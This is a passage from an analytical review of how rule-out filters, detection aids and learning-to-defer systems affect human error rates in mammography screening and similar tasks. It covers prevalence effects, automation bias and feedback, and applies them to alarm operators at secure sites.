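Bernstein and colleagues present their figures to illustrate the method, not to judge Mirai, and other filters may lose far fewer cancers. In the control group of the German study, the program tagged 53% of mammograms as normal, and these contained 25 of the 1,202 cancers that radiologists found, or 2%. Mirai, at a threshold that removes 56% of mammograms, would lose 75 of the 716 cancers that the San Francisco radiologists had found, or 10%. The populations and readers differed, so the comparison is rough. AuntMinnie's *AI can be used to 'rule-out' breast cancer on mammography* reports another simulation,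 with three sets of mammograms, in which a filter removed 20% to 42% of the readings and lost only two cancers that radiologists would have detected.

### The unmeasured gain among retained cases

The 30% gain is hypothetical. Bernstein and colleagues say the true rate is unknown, and no published study appears to have measured it for a rule-out filter. The Swedish and German studies do not provide this rate, because their radiologists also received scores, marks or alerts. Bernstein and colleagues propose having several radiologists read the same cases without AI and then with filters set at different thresholds.

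The Karolinska readers came closest to showing such a gain. On the enriched list, they found a net 75 more cancers than the original radiologists, who had missed 147. But half of the women on that list had cancer, compared with 1% or 2% of those the Mirai filter would keep. The readers also recalled a third of the healthy women, which no screening programme could accept.

Clinics have begun to create enriched lists with real patients, though on a small scale. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* describes an urban hospital that used the Mirai model to select high-risk women for immediate reading. Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms, and 94 women received an immediate result. The researchers compared how long these women and a control group waited for results and further tests. Even at a prevalence of several percent, 94 mammograms would include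 too few cancers to measure a change in the miss rate.

In the 2005 baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a tenfold difference in prevalence shifted the criterion by about 0.47 standard deviations, which gives a rough idea of the effect of prevalence alone. The Mirai filter at a threshold of 0.05 would raise prevalence only from 0.76% to 1.1%, about a sixth of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If radiologists responded like the volunteers in that experiment, their criterion would fall by about 0.08 standard deviations, and they would find about 15 of the 129 cancers that they originally missed and the filter retained. This 12% gain is only about half of the gain required for the filter to break even.

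At a threshold of 0.20, the filter would raise prevalence to 2.2%, and the same calculation gives a gain of about a third. The assumed 30% is therefore more plausible for this filter, but a gain of that size would recover only about 22 cancers, against a net loss of 141.

These estimates may be too high, because some cancers are not visible on the mammogram, or too low, because they account only for prevalence. Radiologists who know that software has retained a mammogram may examine it more suspiciously, and those with fewer mammograms to read may spend more time on each one.

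## Images the algorithm leaves unmarked

Many detection aids, unlike rule-out filters, mark items that look suspicious and leave a person to inspect the rest. That person can still catch a target the software missed, but only by searching the unmarked items properly. The German screening study could not determine whether radiologists overlook cancers in mammograms tagged "normal". Experiments with planted targets and deliberate software errors test more directly whether people miss targets in unmarked items.

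Extra misses in unmarked images have two main explanations. The first is low prevalence, since targets are especially rare among the images that a competent aid leaves unmarked. The second is over-trust, or relying on the aid more than its accuracy justifies. Telling people how often the aid fails should reduce over-trust, but it would not remove the effect of prevalence, because a person who knows how few targets the unmarked images contain still has a reason to search them less.

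### Red boxes on mammograms

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained people with no medical background to find a cancer that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. In the first experiment, 24 people searched without an aid. In the second, another 24 searched with a simulated aid that drew a red box on some images. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box in the wrong place and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. The researchers told participants that the box would probably surround any cancer but could be wrong or absent.

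| Share of cancers missed | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| No aid in use | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Aid in use, but no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At 2% prevalence, people missed cancers in unmarked images more than twice as often as the first group did without the aid. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. Weighted by how often each case occurred, the miss rate was 11.5% with the aid, slightly worse than the 10.2% without it. The aid would have to mark more than 77% of cancers to reduce misses overall, assuming that the miss rates for marked and unmarked cancers stayed the same and that it never marked the wrong place.

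Lower prevalence seems to explain much of the increase. Only 20 of the 3,750 unmarked images that participants saw at low prevalence contained a cancer. That is 0.5%, about a quarter of the prevalence that the unaided group faced. The comparison therefore changes both the presence of an aid and the rarity of cancer in the images compared.

The unaided results allow a rough estimate of the effect of rarity alone. Lowering prevalence from 50% to 2% divided the odds of a cancer by 49 and raised misses from 0.7% to 10.2%, which corresponds to a criterion shift of about 1.2 standard deviations. If the criterion kept shifting at the same rate per unit of log odds, the further drop to 0.5% would raise misses to about 19%. Participants missed 25.8%, but that figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference could be due to chance. In the session with 50% prevalence, 21% of the unmarked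 images held a cancer. The same calculation predicts that participants would miss 2.0% of those cancers, and they missed 1.7%.

This estimate treats early quitting as if it were part of the criterion, and it compares different groups of people. The estimate doesn't rule out over-trust, but it shows that most of the experiment's result can be explained without it.

The response times fit either explanation. At 2% prevalence, people took 0.67 seconds on average to dismiss an unmarked healthy image, compared with 0.93 seconds in the unaided experiment. They needed 1.09 seconds to find a cancer in an unmarked image, so they typically gave up before they would have found one.

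Images with a misplaced box are a better test of over-trust, because prevalence changes less. Of the 1,190 marked images with no cancer inside the box, 20 had a cancer elsewhere. A person who had checked the box and rejected it therefore faced a prevalence of 1.7%, close to the 2% in the unaided search. The miss rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than without the aid, but this difference is about the size of its standard error. Any harm from trusting a misplaced box was small in this experiment.

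### Several kinds of mass

Searching for one familiar cancer is easier than real screening. In three further experiments, Kunar and colleagues asked people to look for any of four cancers and four benign masses, then say which kind they had found. At low prevalence, 4% of the images contained a mass, and half of those masses were cancers.

Without an aid, people missed 20.0% of the cancers at low prevalence. With the aid, they missed 3.0% when the box marked the cancer, 24.4% when it was in the wrong place and 16.3% when there was no box. People now missed unmarked cancers less often than wrongly marked ones, and no more often than the unaided group missed cancers, which neither explanation predicts.

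False alarms help explain why the miss rate did not rise. People reported a mass in 32% of the unmarked healthy images, compared with 13% of healthy images in the unaided experiment. They were more willing to say "present", which hides some misses because a guess counts as a hit when the image contains a cancer. For cancers in unmarked images, d' calculated from the average rates was about 1.4, compared with 2.0 in the unaided search. The aid may therefore have made people search unmarked images less well, although the two groups could also have differed in ability.

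With the results weighted by how often each case occurred, the aid cut the share of cancers missed from 20% to about 10% but raised false alarms from 13% to about 36%. Prevalence made no reliable difference to misses in this experiment, mainly because people missed more than expected when half of the images contained a mass.

The 24.4% miss rate for misplaced boxes is probably too low. Participants pressed a key for "present" or "absent" without pointing to the mass. They reported a mass in 47% of healthy images with a box, so when a cancer was outside the box, some of their correct answers may have come from mistaking the boxed area for a mass. If they made this mistake as often as in healthy images, whether or not they saw the cancer, they overlooked about 46% of those cancers.

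Answers to the follow-up question about the type of mass are some of the best evidence against a pure prevalence explanation. When people detected a mass in an image with a cancer outside the box, they correctly called it a cancer 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box. Cancers and benign masses were equally common inside boxes, outside them and in unmarked images, so a difference in the prevalence of cancer among masses cannot explain the gap. Early quitting cannot explain it either, since people had already reported a mass. An operator might similarly see an intruder outside the marked part of a camera image and decide it was an animal.

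### Looking before the aid appears

Delaying the box might help if it biases people from the moment it appears. Kunar tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, with 10% prevalence and an aid that again marked 60% of cancers correctly. In one condition, the box appeared with the mammogram. In another, people first answered without help, then saw the image again, with a box if the aid had marked anything, and gave a final answer.

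Looking unaided first reduced misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. The benefit came from images with a misplaced box. When the box was in the right place, people who had first looked unaided missed 11% of the cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. When there was no box, looking unaided first made no significant difference.

The share of marked images that held a cancer was the same in both conditions, as was the share of unmarked images that did, so prevalence cannot explain the improvement with misplaced boxes. But people may not have searched better. They spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first. Kunar suggests that a box made them think the aid had detected something they had overlooked, so they changed their answer to "present". If so, some of their correct answers came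 from trusting a box in the wrong place. Kunar recommends having people click on the target in later experiments, which would show whether they had found it.

The lack of a benefit for unmarked images is harder to interpret. During the first look, nobody knew whether the aid would mark the image, so the prevalence was 10% for every image. People could learn that an image was unmarked only at the second look, and 2.9% of unmarked images held a cancer. If people normally stop searching early because they see no box, an unaided first look should have helped. It may not have because people withdrew correct first answers when no box appeared, or because they searched less carefully from the start, knowing that help was coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and others in which people covered less of the image on a first look when they expected an aid than when there was none. Comparing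 the first and final answers for each unmarked cancer would show how many correct answers people withdrew.

Making the aid optional worked less well. In a separate experiment, participants requested it for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, though their false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 17%. An unaided first look therefore protects an operator only if the software always shows its result afterward.

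Kunar also describes eye-tracking experiments by Drew, Guthrie and Reback, who varied prevalence as people searched for a letter T among Ls. A wrong cue from the aid did more harm when targets were rare. Having people click on an area to see the aid's result for it reduced that harm. Drew's participants earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to use the aid more often than Kunar's did.

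### Messages and warnings

A better way to separate the explanations is to change only what people read, keeping the images and the aid's accuracy the same. Patterson and Kunar (2024) did this in *The message matters* with 152 people in four groups. Each person judged 300 mammograms, 10% of which showed a cancer. The aid gave a written message beside the image instead of a box. It correctly warned of a cancer in 20 of the 30 images that had one and wrongly did so in 90 of the 270 healthy images.

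Two groups saw no message on the other 190 images, while the other two saw an explicit negative message, such as "Cancer Absent", on each of them. In every group, 10 of these 190 images (5.3%) contained a cancer. When every image carried a message, people missed more cancers overall, and the gap in misses between images with a warning and images without one was larger. Real prevalence alone doesn't explain these differences, because it was the same in every group.

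This is good evidence that software's labels can add to the misses that rarity causes, but it is weaker than it looks because of an odd result in one group. People who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images and nothing on the rest missed more cancers with the warning than without it. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, which widened the difference between the two kinds of display. The group with the fewest misses saw a firm "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. This suggests that, in alarm software, labelling an event "no threat" may be riskier than leaving it unlabelled.

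Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tried to reduce trust directly. They told half of the participants that the boxes were helpful and the other half that they were fallible. This mild warning had no effect. In the next experiment, they used a stronger warning that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. At 50% prevalence, people who read it missed fewer cancers in images with a misplaced box, but misses in unmarked images did not differ.

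When Kunar and Watson repeated the strong warning at 10% prevalence, it no longer reduced misses of any kind, but it did reduce false alarms on healthy images with a box. People had evidently become more sceptical of the boxes, but that did not help them find the rare cancers that the aid had missed.

These results favour prevalence as the main cause of misses in unmarked images, because those misses did not change when trust did. However, the warning may have been a poor test of this. It told people to ignore boxes, so a person could distrust every box and still believe that an image without one was probably healthy. The groups were also small, with about 20 people each and 20 unmarked cancers per person, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

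Rieger, Marx and Manzey found in 2025 that graded warnings, which show how strong the software's evidence is, led to higher hit rates at low prevalence than yes-or-no warnings did. A graded warning can show that an item fell just below the alarm threshold, whereas a yes-or-no system leaves it looking the same as an item with no sign of a target.

### Screening readers in Nottingham

The participants in these experiments had no medical training. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms with a commercial Lunit program that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

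The researchers chose a set of mammograms with many AI errors, including 14 cancers that the program had missed. The readers' median hit rate on these cancers fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it. With AI, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations, or pauses of the eye, on these mammograms, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort.

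The actual prevalence of cancer in the test cannot explain the drop. Cancer was present in 14 of the 20 mammograms that the program classed as negative (70%) and in 26 of the 40 it classed as positive (65%). A reader who knew these proportions would have searched the negative cases at least as hard as the others.

As with the enriched Karolinska list, readers who trusted a negative result as much as they would in ordinary screening would have relaxed too much. Over-trust is hard to distinguish from the effect of expected prevalence, because trusting a negative result means believing that the image probably contains no cancer.

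With AI, however, readers correctly cleared a larger share of the 14 healthy women whom the program wrongly flagged, 39% compared with 21% without it. That share should have fallen if they had simply followed the program. In one normal mammogram described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without AI, but only two did so when the program showed three suspicious areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

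Low scores like these may have reassured the readers, which would still be a form of trust. But the readers may also have become stricter in general by the second round, which would have lowered both their hits and their false alarms. The Karolinska readers likewise used AI advice mainly to withdraw recalls, and in both studies the round with AI always came second. A group that read the set twice without AI would have shown how much readers' decisions change on a second reading alone.

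The fall in eye fixations, about 6%, is also too small to explain much of the drop in detection, since the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found unaided. They may have looked at some cancers and dismissed them because the program had not marked them, like Kunar's participants who called a cancer outside the box benign.

Other eye-tracking studies suggest that searching less of an image is not always harmful. It does harm only when the target lies in the part left out. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a mammography study by Gommers and others in which AI support led readers to look longer at cancers and cover less of the breast, yet their accuracy improved. The paper also reports a chest X-ray experiment in which readers instead took longer over the images when the aid's marks were visible.

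The 32-point drop applies only to cancers that the program misses. The program in the Karolinska study left 31% of cancers unmarked. If readers' hit rate fell by 32 points on that many cancers, they would miss about ten more of every 100 cancers. That is a serious loss, but better detection of the marked cancers could outweigh it, as the overall gain in the Swedish trial suggests. Taib and colleagues recommend adjusting the program's threshold with these misses in mind. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add marks. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

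### Trust among other professionals

An earlier experiment shows how strongly bad advice can sway professionals once they trust the aid that gives it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

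Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Every image carried a suggestion, so a lower cancer rate in unmarked images cannot explain the fall. Trusting the aid was reasonable at first, since it had made no mistakes. The experiment shows how readers respond when software performs well during a trial period and worse afterwards, as it might after an update or a change of season at an outdoor site.

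Readers do not always trust an algorithm so strongly. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected an AI program more readily than they corrected a person. Those readers were checking positive findings and could add their own, whereas a reader looking at an unmarked image has no specific finding to dispute. Readers may therefore find it easier to reject a wrong mark than to notice a missing one.

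Similarly, in an experiment with 112 professional airport screeners, participants missed more knives when an aid for detecting explosives cued the wrong place. The aid is not designed to find knives, so the lack of a cue gives a screener no reason to treat the rest of the bag as free of them.

Prevalence could explain the result only if bags with a misplaced cue held knives less often than other bags, or if the screeners believed so. The cue may also have drawn their eyes away from the knife and used up time, even if they had no belief about the aid's accuracy. Kunar and Watson found that people still responded to boxes after being told to ignore them, which suggests this distraction is partly involuntary. It would affect images with misplaced marks but not images with no mark.

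### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Kunar's 2017 experiment would have been much more informative with an unaided group that searched at 0.5% prevalence. If that group also missed about a quarter of the cancers, rarity would be enough to explain the misses in unmarked images. If it missed fewer, the difference would measure the effect of having an aid. To encounter 20 cancers, the group would need to see 3,750 images, the same number of unmarked images that the aided participants saw.

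Another test would vary who participants think sorted the images. Researchers could sort mammograms into two piles and tell all participants that 0.5% of the images in one pile show a cancer. They would tell half the participants that software had sorted the images and the other half that the researchers had. Both groups would have the same images and stated prevalence, so only trust in the software could make one group miss more cancers. Sossavi and colleagues used a related design, randomly revealing or concealing whether the first reader was an AI program, but cancer was common in their set.

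A third approach is to improve the aid while keeping prevalence in the unmarked images about the same. Suppose an aid marks a quarter of the images without a target. If 2% of all images hold a target and the aid marks 80% of the targets, about 0.5% of the unmarked images hold one. The figure is about the same if 10% of all images hold a target and the aid marks 96% of them. If people missed more targets in unmarked images with the better aid, that would point to over-trust, because the higher overall prevalence should, if anything, make them readier to report a target.

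Varying overall prevalence alone cannot show which explanation is right. When targets become rarer overall, they also become rarer in the unmarked images, so both explanations allow the harm from a missing mark to grow. The greater harm that Kunar and Drew found at low prevalence is therefore consistent with both. The same limit applies to experiments at Brigham and Women's Hospital, Wolfe's institution, that vary prevalence with a simulated AI and whose results do not appear to have been published. Those results would be most useful if the researchers also recorded how common participants thought targets were in the marked and unmarked images.

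In an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes, Wolfe notes that if 0.4% of women screened have cancer, removing half of the mammograms raises prevalence among the rest to only 0.8%. He asks whether radiologists would behave as if it were much higher. With images that software leaves unmarked, people may instead behave as if targets were even rarer than they are.

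## Deferred cases judged without feedback

In a machine-learning method called learning to defer, software decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a person. Unlike the filters described so far, this software also acts alone on cases it confidently classes as threats, so the person sees neither the obvious threats nor the obviously harmless items. Designers usually assume that people judge a case equally well whatever other cases come with it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They measured which cases the software defers, then varied the mix people received.

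### Which cases the software defers

Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides alone. At 90% coverage, a person receives about one case in ten. Pesenti and colleagues compared three ways to choose those cases. Selective Prediction defers a case when the classifier's highest predicted probability is low. Compare Confidence weighs the classifier's confidence against a prediction of how likely a person is to err. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

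The researchers applied all three methods to chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed the rare condition, a pneumothorax. At 90% coverage, each method deferred about 10% of all X-rays, but Realizable Surrogate deferred 38% of the rare cases, Compare Confidence 46% and Selective Prediction 48%. Pesenti and colleagues argue that this happens because a classifier is less confident about one class than about the others.

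If pneumothorax was as rare in the test images as in the training images, it made up 12% to 16% of the deferred X-rays. Deferral therefore raises prevalence for the person reviewing them, much as a filter does. But the software decided more than half of the rare cases alone, and nobody could correct its mistakes.

Pesenti and colleagues then removed many training examples of one class from other data sets and retrained the software. Among galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with Compare Confidence. Among tweets, it rose from about half to about 90% with all three. A class can make up most of the deferred cases when it is rare in training but common in use. For instance, an alarm classifier trained in summer might defer nearly every alarm caused by snow, and those would then be nearly all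 the alarms the guard saw.

### Classifying 150 galaxies

In the second part of the study, paid online participants classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Non-smooth galaxies have visible structure, such as spiral arms. The images were among those that Realizable Surrogate had deferred. Participants were told that an AI model had judged it better to involve a person, but they never learned whether their answers were right.

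The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three mixes, all drawn from the same 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth images. They recruited 300 people and analysed 226, excluding those who had left the browser tab more than once. The two approximate figures in the table follow from the overall accuracies.

| Share classified correctly | 90% smooth | 50% smooth | 10% smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
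| Smooth galaxies | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Non-smooth galaxies | 86% | about 78% | about 65% |
| All galaxies | 65% | 75% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever class was common, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Someone who always gave the common answer would have been right 90% of the time.

People were only slightly worse at telling the galaxies apart, despite the ten-point drop in overall accuracy. If "non-smooth" counts as the target, the average accuracies give a d' of about 1.4 in the first two groups and 1.2 in the third. Most of the change was in the criterion, which differed by about 0.6 standard deviations between the two uneven groups. In both uneven groups, people gave the rare answer for about 40% of the images, although it was right for only 10%. Ordinary mistakes account for much of this excess, since people with the error rates of the evenly mixed group would still have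 given the rare answer for about 30% of the images.

Pesenti and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "B" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test may doubt themselves and choose something else, because they expect the right answers to be mixed. People who expect a balanced set of galaxies might likewise change a correct "smooth" to "non-smooth" after a long run of smooth ones. The instructions may have encouraged this expectation by showing six examples of each class.

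To test the explanation, the researchers examined the trials on which people gave a different answer than on the previous trial. These switches were correct less often after a longer run of identical answers in the two uneven groups, but not in the evenly mixed group. Pesenti and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and the evidence inconclusive.

The evidence is weaker still, because the same pattern would appear even if people ignored runs. When most galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the switch that ends it is usually to "non-smooth". That answer is usually wrong because few of the galaxies are non-smooth. If a person was as accurate on each type of galaxy as the mostly smooth group, but never let earlier answers affect later ones, about 64% of their switches would be correct after a single answer and only 43% after a run of five.

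The main result does not depend on this analysis, but it is limited by the task, which took novices about ten minutes. Neither class of galaxy was dangerous, mistakes had no consequences, and participants did not have to search for anything. They also had no default answer like an alarm operator's "nothing there". They knew that every image was hard for software to classify, which may have made an even split between the two classes seem plausible.

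### Prevalence-induced concept change

Psychologists had already found a similar reversal. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that when examples of something become rare, people widen their idea of what counts as one. In the first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots on a purple-to-blue scale was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the scale was 50% for the first 200 trials and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. For the other group, the share stayed at 50% and the students' answers did not change.

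The effect also occurred with more complex judgments. In another study, 48 students decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces looked threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to classify more of the neutral ones as threats. People who reviewed 240 research proposals began to reject ethically ambiguous ones once clearly unethical ones became rare.

Widening a category resembles lowering the decision criterion, whereas people usually raise it when targets are rare. Levari and colleagues did not calculate a criterion, because there is no correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue. But there is a correct answer to whether an intruder set off an alarm, so a guard who starts counting foxes as intruders is making mistakes.

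Levari and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the change. They told students that blue dots would become less common, asked them to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The effect persisted each time, although its estimated size was about 30% smaller among students who could earn the money than among those given no special instructions. The effect was much the same whether prevalence dropped abruptly or gradually.

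The students' judgments changed even though they had been warned that blue dots were becoming rarer. The warning gave them less reason to try to keep a steady mix of answers, as in the test-taker's effect, so the result is some evidence against that explanation. Levari and colleagues favour the explanation that people compare each item with others they have seen recently, so a purplish-blue dot looks bluer after a long series of purple ones. A warning would not prevent that. The result also casts doubt on Pesenti and colleagues' suggestion to tell people that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed.

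In the most relevant of the seven studies for filters, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and students became less willing to call a dot blue. A filter also makes targets more common. If operators responded like these students, they would become less willing to report a threat just when more of their alarms were real. The study had only 22 participants, but the galaxy experiment found a shift in the same direction.

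### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained why rarity made observers stricter in most search experiments but more lenient in Levari's. In a pilot experiment, people became stricter when they got feedback, with a standardised effect size of 1.2, and more lenient when they did not, with an effect half as large. The coloured-dot experiment described earlier confirmed both shifts in 51 people. They then repeated the experiment with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded.

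*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the comparison to visual search. One group received feedback after every trial, and another received none. The table lists these experiments alongside Wolfe's online study of skin lesions.

| Task | People | Prevalences | Effect of rarity with feedback | Effect of rarity without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
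| Blue or purple dots | 51 | 50%, then 10% | Fewer "blue" answers | More "blue" answers |
| Rounded or bumpy shapes | 48 | 50%, then 10% | Fewer "rounded" answers | More "rounded" answers, but only in people who had not yet had feedback |
| Letter T among Ls | 106 with feedback, 98 without | 80% and 20% | More misses, shorter searches | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |
| Melanomas among moles | 803 | 50% and 20% | More misses | Fewer misses, not statistically significant |

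All four tasks produced the usual low-prevalence effect with feedback, but the effect disappeared or reversed without it. Lyu and colleagues describe a study with a similar pattern among experts, in which fingerprint examiners became stricter at low prevalence with feedback but did not shift in either direction without it.

Cox's result shows why a reversal in the criterion may not reduce misses. People searching for a T among Ls usually recognise it when they look directly at it, so most misses probably occur because they stop searching before they reach it. If so, being more willing to answer "present" adds false alarms but recovers few missed targets. Cox found no reliable change in how long people without feedback searched before answering "absent", which fits this account.

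Feedback can also affect decisions after it stops. In the shape experiment, people who had just finished the part with feedback kept their strict criterion when the feedback ended. In Wolfe's study, only the blocks with feedback significantly affected decisions in the next block. Operators whose instructors explain their mistakes during training may therefore keep the criterion they developed there when they later work without feedback.

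### What people learn from feedback

Schwark and others suggest one mechanism in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), the study in which researchers falsely told observers that they had missed targets. They propose that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. If p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the two kinds of error are equally numerous when:

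**p × m = (1 − p) × f**

If an observer makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate at 50% prevalence and is 99 times as high at 1%. With a d' of 2.5, this observer would miss about 11% of targets at 50% prevalence and about 52% at 1%. That is a large low-prevalence effect, although the ideal observer would miss even more targets at 1% prevalence (72%).

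People can aim for this balance only if they learn about both kinds of error. Those who learn about neither can rely only on their own answers, which is how Lyu and colleagues explain the lenient shift. Feedback that reveals false alarms but hides misses should make people stricter at any prevalence. No experiment described here tested this prediction, and Lyu and colleagues list delayed and incomplete feedback as open questions.

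Feedback also shows people how common targets are. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* argues that this partly explains how feedback works when people have no prior information. If so, telling people the prevalence should have some of the same effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that fits this prediction. University students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. The researchers told them the share of cancerous cells before each block but gave no feedback after the practice trials. Students in the low-prevalence group missed 51% of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. As prevalence increased, misses fell and false alarms rose. People can therefore show the ordinary low-prevalence effect without feedback if they know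 that targets are rare.

This seems to conflict with Levari's finding that a warning did not help, but Levari's students learned only that blue dots would become less common, not how rare they would be, and had no right answers to aim for. In *Great expectations*, Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) found that small differences in the initial instructions strongly affected searches without feedback. They note that radiologists and aviation screeners often get no immediate feedback, so their expectations may largely determine how they perform.

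The blood-cell experiment also shows when second opinions fail. Suppose three people judge a cell independently and each is right with probability P. The majority is right with this probability:

**P³ + 3P²(1 − P)**

If judges err independently and each is right about a target less than half the time, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single judge. At 10% prevalence, students correctly identified slightly fewer than half of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed more of these cells than individual students did. Adding a second or third guard would not help if the majority decided and all of the guards had become too reluctant to treat an alarm as real. Escalating an alarm whenever any one guard was suspicious would catch more intruders but also produce more false alarms.

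### Changing the feedback on a labelling platform

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Users got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed a cancerous blood cell. The other third were test images with known answers, mixed in at random, and users got feedback on each. The share of cancerous cells among the test images was 20% for some users and 50% for others. In each group, some users answered yes or no, and the rest gave a probability that the cell was cancerous. The experiment included 290 people, who each judged at least 200 images.

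When 20% of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and made false alarms on 10% to 15% of the harmless ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer and made more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images without feedback were the same in both cases, so the images with feedback had changed how users judged them.

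Some of the change may be an ordinary response to prevalence, because the extra cancerous cells raised their share of all the images from 20% to 30%. Users also had a reason to adopt whatever criterion suited the test images, because only those images counted toward their rankings. An alarm operator who received occasional test alarms with feedback would have less reason to do this, unless supervisors scored the tests.

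Where users had given probabilities, the researchers could correct the answers afterwards. They used a standard formula in which p is the stated probability and q the corrected one:

**ln[q / (1 − q)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β**

A positive β raises every probability, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them. For example, if α is 1, a β of 1.7 turns a stated probability of 36% into about 75%. Epping and colleagues estimated α and β from the test images.

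When 20% of the test images showed cancer, correcting each person separately raised individual miss rates to about 60% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that one person's test answers are too few for a stable correction. Another, simpler reason may be that the researchers counted any probability below 50% as a "no", and when targets are rare, an accurate probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50%.

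The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of nine people for each image and applied the formula a second time, to the averages. This reduced misses to about 9% and kept false alarms at about 3%. A majority of nine yes-or-no votes missed 28%. Before the second correction, the averages were far too low. Roughly three-quarters of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% showed a cancerous cell. Averaging understates the evidence when several people are each mildly suspicious for partly different reasons, because together they provide more evidence than one of them does.

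The correction reduces misses without anyone having to judge differently, but it requires many test images with known answers and several opinions on each case. A night shift at an alarm station may have only one or two people and a few seconds per alarm. The study also covered only one medical task, and even its lower prevalence, 20%, is high for security work.

Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the users' labels, and the errors carried over. In the group whose test images were 20% cancerous cells, a classifier trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of the cancerous cells, nearly as many as the votes themselves. Of that group's labels, the corrected averages produced the classifier with the fewest misses. If a site retrained its alarm filter on guards' past decisions, the filter could learn to clear the kinds of intrusion that guards had wrongly dismissed, and guards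 would then see even fewer of them.

### Predicting how operators respond to a filter

Whether an operator reports too few threats or too many depends on prevalence, feedback on past decisions, and how common the operator believes threats to be. The effect of a filter is therefore uncertain.

The filter in the opening example passed 90% of threats and 10% of harmless items, which multiplied the odds of a threat by nine. Raising prevalence from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by the same factor, and in the original baggage experiment it reduced misses from 16% to 7%. In the galaxy study, where nobody got feedback, misses rose instead. People missed 14% of non-smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images and about 22% when they made up half. For smooth galaxies, the figures were 21% and 28%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

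These tasks differ too much from a guard's work for the results to predict a guard's performance. The results do show that the benefit of a higher prevalence could disappear or reverse where operators rarely learn the outcome of an alarm, as may happen at many secure sites. Telling guards what share of flagged alarms is real might restore some of the benefit, if they respond to a stated prevalence as the students in the blood-cell experiment did. But if the share is still low, this information could make guards less willing to judge an alarm real.

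Testing a filter in a simulator that gives guards the right answer after every alarm may overstate its benefit. Guards may well report more threats there once the filter has raised prevalence, but they might show no such gain on duty, where they get no feedback on most decisions. A simulator trial would be a better guide if it withheld feedback or gave only as much as guards receive at work.

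## Alarm assessment at nuclear sites and the 2012 Y-12 break-in

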